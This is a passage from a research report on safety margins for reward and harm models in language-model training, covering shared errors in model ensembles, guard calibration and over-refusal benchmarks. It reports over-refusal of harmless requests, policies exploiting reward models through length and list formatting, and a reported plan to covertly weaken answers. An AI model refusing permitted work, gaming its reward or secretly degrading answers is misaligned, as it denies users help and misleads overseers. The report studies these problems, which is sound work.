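The guarantees for shrinkage and posterior sampling depend on the prior. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. If the designer assumes that the reward for oddly formatted replies averages 4 when it really averages 0, shrinkage reduces the score of 8.0 to 5.6 instead of the correct 3.1. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the error in the prior mean, so it is largest for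 the noisiest scores, which a wide search also tends to select.

This argument supports pessimism about reward as much as pessimism about harm. But instead of adding a margin, the designer can use a lower reward prior and a higher harm prior for unfamiliar replies, if experience shows that such replies are usually worse than they look. The prior may also be too pessimistic already, and a margin would then make the error larger.

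There may be no sound basis for any prior. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* argues that people sometimes can't assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine, and that this may apply to problems raised by AI. A defender of expected values can reply that any decision implies a probability. If H is 99B, a designer who refuses is acting as if the chance of harm were at least 1%, and can ask whether that is plausible.

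### Losses too large to estimate

Suppose an answer is worth B and has one chance in a million of contributing to a disaster whose harm is 10 million times B. The expected harm is 10B, so the system should refuse. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected harm is 0.1B, and the system should answer. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure, since no harm model trained on a few thousand labels can distinguish one in a million from one in 100 million.

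This supports harm-side pessimism, because a chat reply can rarely do as much good as a disaster does damage. But averaging already leads to caution here. If the two probabilities are equally credible, their mean is about one in two million, the expected loss is about 5B, and the system refuses even without a margin. Expected values fail if the harm model assigns the disaster zero probability, but an ensemble that shares this mistake won't produce a useful margin either.

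Some people would go further and accept no risk of catastrophe for an ordinary benefit. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves results that illustrate how hard it is to reconcile two plausible versions of the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Since almost every useful answer carries some tiny risk, a system designed to allow no such trade-off would have to refuse almost every request.

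*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight: dislike of not knowing the probabilities, and the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. The paper finds the second a better foundation for the precautionary principle. If that is right, the principle gives little support to margins that grow with uncertainty and fits better with methods that put extra weight on a policy's worst replies, such as conditional value at risk.

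### Which kind of caution is easier to check

Ramirez and colleagues argued that outsiders can contest a limit more easily than a penalty weight, and a similar argument applies to margins. The US Clean Air Act, which Sunstein cites as an example of precaution in law, requires air quality standards that protect public health while "allowing an adequate margin of safety". People can debate whether a stated margin is adequate without first agreeing on how much benefit would offset a case of asthma. This favours caution about harm, because harm has a public limit to which a designer can add a margin, and reward usually has no such limit.

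The argument works only if the margin is visible, and training the harm model itself to overestimate hides the margin by mixing evidence and caution in one number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to precautionary standards of evidence, that giving more weight to signs of danger than to signs of safety distorts people's beliefs over time. Defenders reply that regulators and scientists have different aims and can reasonably use different standards.

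A developer who keeps the unadjusted estimate can check it against outcomes. Among answers with an estimated 0.5% chance of harm, about one in 200 should turn out to be harmful. If the true figure is one in 50, the model needs correcting, and the developer knows by how much. A developer who keeps only the raised estimate can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the model or the added margin.

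## Whether uncertainty estimates detect the errors that matter

Pessimism changes a score only when the system assigns uncertainty to it. Hahami and colleagues accept that the variance term in their formula for pessimistic rewards helps only if it tracks actual gaps in what the reward model has learned. If a harm model is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is close to zero, even a large margin will make little difference.

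### When all the harm models agree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains five harm models, sets the harm limit at 3, and adds one standard deviation to each average score.

| Reply | Five harm scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Raised score | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, one model recognizes it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Dangerous, no model recognizes it | 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 8 |
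| Harmless, on an unusual topic | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The margin correctly blocks the first reply, because one model's score differs from the others by enough to push the total over the limit. The second reply is just as dangerous but passes, and the developer would need a margin of more than 30 standard deviations to block it. Even the highest of its five scores is only 1.1. The margin also blocks the third reply, which is harmless.

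Training can make this worse, because once the margin rules out replies like the first, a policy still being optimized for reward under the limit is more likely to produce replies like the second. Pessimism about reward won't prevent this either if the reward models all overrate the same reply.

Shared errors can also cause needless refusals. Five harm models trained on Safe RLHF's comparisons could all overestimate the harm of harmless replies that contain sensitive words. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's own harm model did this. Because the five models would agree, the margin would be small, and removing it would not make the system answer.

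### What ensembles of reward models missed

The first systematic evidence on shared errors came from a study of reward models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues.

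The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two of the largest models (3 billion parameters) each scored 64 summaries, their top-scoring summaries matched 43% of the time if the models shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't. On average, a model gave its top summary a score of 2.88. Other models gave that summary 2.63 if they had the same pretraining and 2.35 if they didn't. Comparing models with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as comparing models with different pretraining (0.25 points against 0.53).

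The next table gives results for the largest models, with 64 candidates per prompt for summaries and 32 for dialogue. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen reply higher than one from the starting policy.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Different fine-tuning, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
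| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Different pretraining, worst case | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Differences in pretraining helped, but pessimism added nothing at this reward model size. The plain mean did best on both tasks, so the benefit came from averaging out individual errors. Pessimistic rules slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward models on the summarization task. The larger reward model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, also favored the ensembles' choices but showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning.

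Several exploits survived even in ensembles of reward models with different pretraining. In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so disagreement among the models did not reveal the exploits.

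Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization pushes the policy into those regions. An ensemble of harm models could fail in the same way, for example if every member learned that replies with a disclaimer tend to be safe.

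Models trained on comparisons have arbitrary zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the middle of the pair towards zero. This would only partly solve the problem for harm. Five harm models would share a common scale, but zero would mark the middle of a typical pair, which may not be where replies become unsafe.

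### Why a larger ensemble doesn't help

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as n grows, the true performance of a policy trained on the average of n reward models converges to that of a policy trained on the average of infinitely many. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the gap. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it converges to the policy that is best according to the biased reward.

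The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from the same distribution of training runs, that rewards are bounded, and that training finds the exact optimum under a KL penalty. It covers only averaging, and the paper has no ensemble experiments. The rate can also be uninformative in practice, because the worst-case constant in the bound is about 5 billion when rewards are between −1 and 1 and the KL coefficient is 0.1.

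In the same framework, a shared bias matters more when the KL penalty is weak. Overrating a reply by one point multiplies its weight in the optimal policy, before rescaling, by e^(1/coefficient), which is about 7 at a KL coefficient of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the part of the error that averages away from the part that doesn't. In their simplest case, the error of model j on a reply is c + u_j, where c is common to all the models and u_j is particular to one. If these parts are independent and there are J models, then

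variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The common part affects only the first line and the disagreement measures only the individual part, so the two can move in opposite directions. With five models:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.02 |

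A margin based on disagreement would be largest in the first row, where the average is most accurate, and smallest in the last, where it is least accurate. Adding models hardly helps in the last row, because the variance can't fall below 4.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the common part of the models' errors from their scores alone. Suppose five harm models all give a reply a score of 1. The models may be correct, or the true harm may be 8 and every model 7 too low. Any formula that uses only the scores gives the same answer in both cases. This result requires the scores to be on a common scale, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs outside evidence about harm or a further assumption about how the models fail.

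Their bound on what a search can exploit also assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. If v is the variance parameter of the error in the models' average score, picking the highest-scoring of K replies overstates quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any offset that affects all replies to a prompt equally. Adding models cannot reduce v below the level set by the error they share, so a wide search can exploit that error however many models the developer adds.

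In one of their tests, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model can't be distinguished from an error the four share. A second test used mathematics problems with known answers. Using five reward models instead of one to choose among 32 replies raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean score was not significantly better than using the mean alone, but the model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so this test could easily have missed a small advantage.

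### Are harm models worse placed than reward models?

There are three reasons to expect harm models to make more confident errors. Serious harms are rare in ordinary conversations, so a harm model may have few examples of them. Labelers usually follow a written policy with a fixed list of harms, so every model trained on their labels shares the policy's omissions. New kinds of harm, such as a new way of attacking software, are missing from the data.

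The first reason is the weakest, because developers can collect extra harmful examples. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for instance, Lek, Mălan and colleagues trained a safety classifier on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. But rarity matters if the system has to find the harmful examples itself. In the robot experiments with an upper bound on harm, the bound was lower than the true harm early in training on the task where harm was rare.

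There is better evidence for the second and third reasons. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, missed 15% of violations in a set of harmful content, but 46% of attacks that plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The classifier wrongly blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both tests. Its list of harms concerns content and was not written for attacks on agents.

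A developer can check a harm model's estimated chance of harm against outcomes, an advantage over a general helpfulness score, which has no such natural test. Optimization also puts less pressure on a harm model when the limit on harm doesn't restrict the policy.

No study seems to have directly compared reward uncertainty with harm uncertainty in language models, or tested whether disagreement among several harm models predicts overlooked harm. Chittepu and colleagues' setup would suit such a test because it trains reward and harm models on the same dataset with the same loss. A researcher could train an ensemble of each, optimize a policy, and ask people to label the replies on which each ensemble's members agreed. The claim that harm models are worse placed is plausible, mainly for unfamiliar harms, but remains unproven.

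### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

The nearest evidence comes from guard models, classifiers that check prompts or replies for harm in deployed systems. Researchers usually report a guard model's expected calibration error. To compute it, they group verdicts by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a guard is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and 80 are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

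Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

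Calibration also depended on which assistant wrote the reply. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. When a policy is trained against a harm model, the policy's style changes, so the harm model's confidence may become less reliable during training.

Some newer guards are better calibrated. The classifier built by Lek and colleagues compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the whole text, whereas most guards predict only the label. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong recent guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after a simple correction. By contrast, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were almost exactly zero or one. When the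 researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harm. A modest margin changes almost no verdicts with such scores, because so few of them lie between "certainly safe" and "certainly harmful".

A model can have a low calibration error and still miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones. On average, the guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%. Most of these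 models are small by current standards. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer OpenAI model, missed 19.4%.

Hu also tried temperature scaling, which makes a model less confident by dividing the log-odds of each verdict by a constant. It cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of the items by confidence. A harmful item that the model had ranked among the most surely safe therefore kept its rank. Temperature scaling gives a designer better-calibrated probabilities to compare with a limit, but it doesn't identify which confident verdicts are wrong.

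Optimization can undo even perfect calibration. Suppose a harm model gives each of 10,000 replies a 1% chance of harm, and exactly 100 are harmful. If a policy then becomes ten times as likely to choose each of those 100, perhaps because they get higher rewards, about 9% of the replies it chooses from this group will be harmful, while the harm model's estimate stays at 1%.

### "Pessimism's Paradox"

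*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that caution can itself make a policy more likely to go wrong in later training. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They did this with three values of β, a setting that keeps the policy closer to its starting point at larger values. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, while tracking its accuracy on school mathematics questions.

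Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward score was ahead of accuracy, each measured relative to its starting value. Damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. They argue that a conservative policy produces less varied replies, which are unfamiliar to the reward models, so the models disagree more and further training exploits their errors.

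Only some of the measurements fit this explanation. Disagreement rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. But the variety of the policies' outputs, measured by entropy, barely differed between the three versions, and the most conservative version's replies were closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it. In addition, the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the paper's proposition that it falls.

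The damage figures are fragile too. The measure excludes periods when the gap between reward and accuracy was negative, which was most of the time. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means the reward score was behind accuracy. The second stage of training also used a stronger penalty when β was higher, so the study can't separate the effect of cautious early training from the effect of a stronger penalty later. With three settings and one model, damage would increase in this order by chance one time in six.

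Even if the effect is real, it concerns staying close to a starting policy. The experiment did not test lowering uncertain rewards. A penalty for disagreement between the reward models might have helped, because they disagreed most where the reported damage was greatest. The study does give a reason to check whether a cautious policy stays safe when training continues.

### Finding confident errors

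A developer can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, so they need evidence that doesn't come from the same models and data. Using models with different pretraining helps, but a different kind of check is better. For the sleeping-medicine request, a program could compare the doses in a reply with a drug database, and a pharmacist could read the reply. If both disagree with five harm models, the developer has evidence of a shared error that a sixth harm model would probably not have provided.

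The sources also have to be reliable. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent outside checks can cancel out each other's noise, and recommend pairs that work differently, such as an exact test and a separate learned judge. Two learned judges may not be good enough. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, the scores of two judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where no exact answer could settle which judge was right.

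Developers can also have people who don't see the harm scores audit replies that pass the harm limit. If auditors check 300 random replies and find none harmful, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such replies are harmful. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 replies, again with none harmful. The replies should come from the policy after training, because an audit of ordinary replies would miss errors that the policy learned to exploit during training. The held-out test in HC-RLHF uses new prompts but the same harm model as training, so it isn't an independent check.

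Human review often covers only the cases where a model is unsure. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case itself when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person or a stronger model. On three unfamiliar types of task, it decided 73% to 78% of cases itself. This saves reviewers' time, but nobody checks the confident mistakes. In Hu's experiment, sending the less confident half of the items to reviewers left Gemma-2-9B with an error rate of 8.4% on the other half, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate on the other half was still 24.7%, because many of its mistakes were confident.

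Suppose a system produces 2,000 doubtful replies, of which 10% are harmful, and 98,000 confident ones, of which 0.5% are harmful. The confident group contains 490 harmful replies and the doubtful group 200. Reviewers who can read 1,000 replies will find about 100 harmful ones if they read only doubtful replies. If they read 500 from each group, they will find about 50 in the doubtful group and two or three in the confident group.

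The split gives a 92% chance of finding at least one harmful reply that the system was confident about, though it looks inefficient as a way to remove harmful replies one at a time. A single example can lead the developer to a whole class of similar errors. Reviewers should choose some of the confident replies at random, since a search aimed at known dangers could miss the same things as the harm models. They can spend the rest of the time set aside for confident replies on those with unusually high rewards, which a policy that exploits the harm model is most likely to produce.

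## Whether refusing is a safe default

Harm-side pessimism depends on having a fallback, which for a chat assistant usually means refusing. The sleeping-medicine example gave refusal a harm of 0.2 ± 0.1, so no realistic margin could rule out refusing. If refusals are almost harmless, a wide margin only reduces helpfulness somewhat. Otherwise, the margin may replace one harm with another.

### How a margin becomes over-refusal

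Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 990 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. A harm model scores each request, and the assistant refuses those that score above a cut-off. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. Adding a margin of one point to every score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by one point.

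| Cut-off | Needless refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 157 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 495 | 0.01 |

Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 prevents about 1.4 harmful answers and adds about 135 needless refusals, or 99 for each harmful answer prevented. Lowering it again, from 1 to 0, adds nearly 1,600 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A designer who thinks a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal would do equally well with a cut-off of 1 or 2, and best with 1.5.

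A more accurate harm model can reduce harmful answers without adding needless refusals. If the harmful requests scored 4 on average instead of 3, a cut-off of 2 would let through only 0.2 harmful answers, the same as with the margin, and needless refusals would stay at 22.5.

The number of needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented also depends on who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If 10% of these users' requests are harmful instead of 1%, lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 adds only 9 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This caution responds to evidence about the user, so a designer who uses expected values could adopt it too.

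### The harm that a refusal can do

Someone who asks how to come off a sleeping medicine and gets no answer may simply stop taking it, which is dangerous with some of these medicines. The cut-off of B/(B + H) for the probability of harm treats a refusal as worth zero. If refusing does harm R, the assistant should answer when

p < (B + R)/(B + H).

With H at 99B and R equal to B, the cut-off doubles from 1% to 2%.

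A consistent pessimist would also raise the estimated harm of refusing, because nobody knows what the user will do next. A harm model's uncertainty about refusals is small because refusals are worded similarly, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain the user's next action is.

Harm models don't even score refusals reliably. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user wanted sensitive information from government databases, and the reply warned against social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) as dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's harm model scored this reply 0.70, where anything above zero counts as harmful, apparently because it contained alarming words.

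### Counting refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest contains such prompts along with matching unsafe ones. One of its harmless prompts is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about closing a computer program. Llama 2 refused to answer it, on the grounds that it couldn't help anyone harm a living being, including a Python process. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of such harmless prompts, and its hardest subset contains those closest to the boundary with harmful ones.

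*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models that anyone can download. The models gave more than 7.1 million replies to prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets about demographic groups. Two language models classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
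|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.00 |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62 | 8.95 | 11.11 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 | 1.56 |

Airavata refused the most harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. The correlation between the two rates across all the models was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is almost no help in judging its safety.

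That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, which suggests some trade-off, although with so few models it could be chance (p is about 0.09). A comparison between models also can't show what happens when a developer adds a margin to one of them. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a better model can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Within any one model, a stricter cut-off still means more refusals and fewer harmful answers. The audit does establish that a developer can't infer safety from a high refusal rate.

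The measurements of over-refusal are also more consistent than those of harm. The correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.99 for over-refusal but 0.36 for harmful answers. One judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to hostile prompts as unsafe, and the other rated ten times as many. They disagreed mainly about replies that combined a disclaimer with some help. A developer who uses such figures to tune a margin will therefore know its effect on over-refusal much better than its effect on harm.

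### Answers without the substance

A model can pass XSTest and OR-Bench even if it answers every harmless prompt badly. To detect this, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, in *Who Pays More for Safety?* GPT-5-mini judged which version replied more helpfully to harmless but sensitive prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset.

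On the hard subset, differences between languages closely followed differences in how often the models refused. On the other two sets, refusal rates hardly differed between languages but helpfulness did, so a test that counts only refusals would miss this loss. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more usable steps and examples or covered more of the question.

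Developers can also weaken answers deliberately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic planned to subtly degrade Claude Fable 5's replies, without the user knowing, when prompts appeared aimed at developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said a weaker model would openly answer such requests instead, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A visible refusal at least lets users look elsewhere, but they may rely on an answer if they don't know it was weakened.

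### What developers aim for and report

Anthropic's constitution, a public document about how its Claude models should behave, says that an unhelpful reply is not automatically safe. It says excessive caution has real downsides that are only sometimes worth accepting. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best reply across all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one requester in a million would misuse the answer. It should help with others, where the possible harm is small, even if most requesters have bad intentions. This is close to maximizing expected value with a very heavy weight on severe harm. The constitution also lists a few things Claude should never do, and this list works like a fixed limit.

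Anthropic's models are more cautious in some areas than in others. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models, and describes the rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as very low on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. In tests of cybersecurity coding requests, however, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but, as Anthropic acknowledges, also refused more harmless ones.

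For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" in the classifiers that block cyber requests, and said the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. Its reasons were that the model is more capable in this area and that the classifiers still need to become more robust and raise fewer false alarms. Only the second is a reason for a margin, since the first justifies giving harm more weight.

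Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* includes a statement by Anthropic that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model. The fewer than 5% that did include requests that the classifiers were right to flag, and the share could be much higher among people who work in security or biology.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra does better on both counts, it must be better at telling requests apart or at answering them safely, because a stricter cut-off alone would have made it less helpful. These results can't be compared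 with Anthropic's, since each company uses its own prompts. OpenAI also chose difficult prompts and warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary use.

### Harmless wording as a trigger

Over-refusal can happen without any margin. The harmful requests used to train a model to refuse also contain harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a training request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training can also link "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing. The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

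To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They kept a cleaned request only if GPT-4o answered it. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the cleaned requests. When ordinary harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. That model refused 45% when GPT-4o had reworded the cleaned requests to be much less like the originals.

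Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones. The figures are percentages.

| | Before training | Ordinary examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics questions refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
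| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (average of three sets) | 83.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics questions, but the model also answered harmful requests more often. It still refused most of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the table doesn't show whether the answers were any good. The models are small and old, and few developers would release one that refuses almost every mathematics question. But the experiment isolates the cause well, because the model refused questions that nobody would consider dangerous.

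Developers need to know whether an over-refusal comes from the margin for uncertainty or from a confident error, because the remedies differ. Suppose an assistant refuses any question whose harm score plus a margin of one standard deviation exceeds 2. A harm model scores a question about killing a Python process at 3.0 ± 0.1 and a question about the dose of a rare medicine at 1.4 ± 0.8, so the assistant refuses both. It would answer the medical question without the margin, and more labels on similar questions might shrink the margin enough for it to answer anyway. The Python score is a confident error, so removing the margin would not help, and only better training data would.

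Developers can also build caution into the labels. When Pandit and colleagues built their own harm model, they deliberately labeled a reply unsafe if it contained anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intention. A model that learns such labels correctly will give a locksmith's training manual a high harm score. The developer chooses this caution, as with a margin, but setting the margin to zero doesn't remove it.

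### Who bears the cost

If the safety margin grows with uncertainty, the assistant will refuse more harmless requests from people whose requests are rare in the training data. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a language with a hundredth as many labels as English has a standard error ten times as large. Suppose the margin is 0.1 for English and 1.0 for the other language, and the harm scores of harmless requests in both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the assistant refuses whenever the score plus the margin exceeds 2, it refuses 2.9% of harmless requests in English and 15.9% in the other language.

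Yoon and colleagues tested whether safety training worsens replies more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, using 100 prompts per language from each of the three test sets. They measured this by how often the judge preferred the version without refusals. The next table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was in each language than in English. The last column includes only pairs of replies of similar length, because judges may favor longer ones.

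| Model | Average of five languages | Similar length only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Safety training damaged answers clearly more outside English than in English for two of the four models, about equally for one and less for one. The researchers attribute the Qwen3 result to its safety training often failing to take effect in other languages, which left answers intact but also let through more harm.

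In a recheck of three of the models, the judge preferred the safety-trained version in 68% of English comparisons and 56% of Korean ones. Removing the tendency to refuse may have damaged the models in other ways. The results therefore show that safety-trained models compare less well outside English, but not that the training made answers worse overall.

The study doesn't test whether margins for uncertainty cause the gap. It didn't measure how uncertain any harm model was, and the models may have had no such margins. One of its findings points to a different cause. In many cases, safety training reduced unsafe replies less in other languages than in English and also led to more needless refusals. A wider margin should make a model refuse more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. Noisier judgments would explain both problems. In the cut-off example, raising the standard deviation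 of the scores from 1 to 1.5 while keeping the cut-off at 2 increases needless refusals from 23 to 90 and harmful answers from 1.6 to 2.5.

A group may also face more refusals when data about it are plentiful. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in one demographic set, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who said only that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate. The researchers suspect that safety training data contain many examples of hatred toward prominent racial and religious groups and few about disability. If so, the needless refusals came from having many harmful examples, which fits the refusal-trigger explanation, and thin data led the model to miss harm.

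### Between a full answer and a refusal

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from a choice between full compliance and refusal. That choice depends on guessing the user's intention. It works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be safe for anyone to read but detailed instructions could help an attacker. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", replies that are as helpful as the safety policy allows, whatever the user's apparent intention. In OpenAI's comparisons, the new training made the model both safer and more helpful.

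In this report's terms, safe-completion training applies a harm limit to the answer instead of the request, which gives a cautious system more options. Suppose the assistant in the sleeping-medicine example can only refuse or give the specific answer. Harm-side pessimism then makes it refuse, and the user gets a reward of 1.0 instead of 7.0. If the assistant can also give general advice, the user gets 4.0, so the margin lowers the reward by 3.0 instead of 6.0.

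Partial answers therefore make pessimism about harm easier to defend, but they also make errors in the reward model matter more. Once the harm model has blocked the full answer, the reward model has little effect if the only alternative is refusal, but if many partial answers are available, it has to distinguish useful general advice from padding. In the earlier example, pessimism about harm alone led to the long, flattering answer, while pessimism about both reward and harm led to the general advice. Caution about both scores is thus more important for a system trained on safe completions than for one that only answers or refuses.

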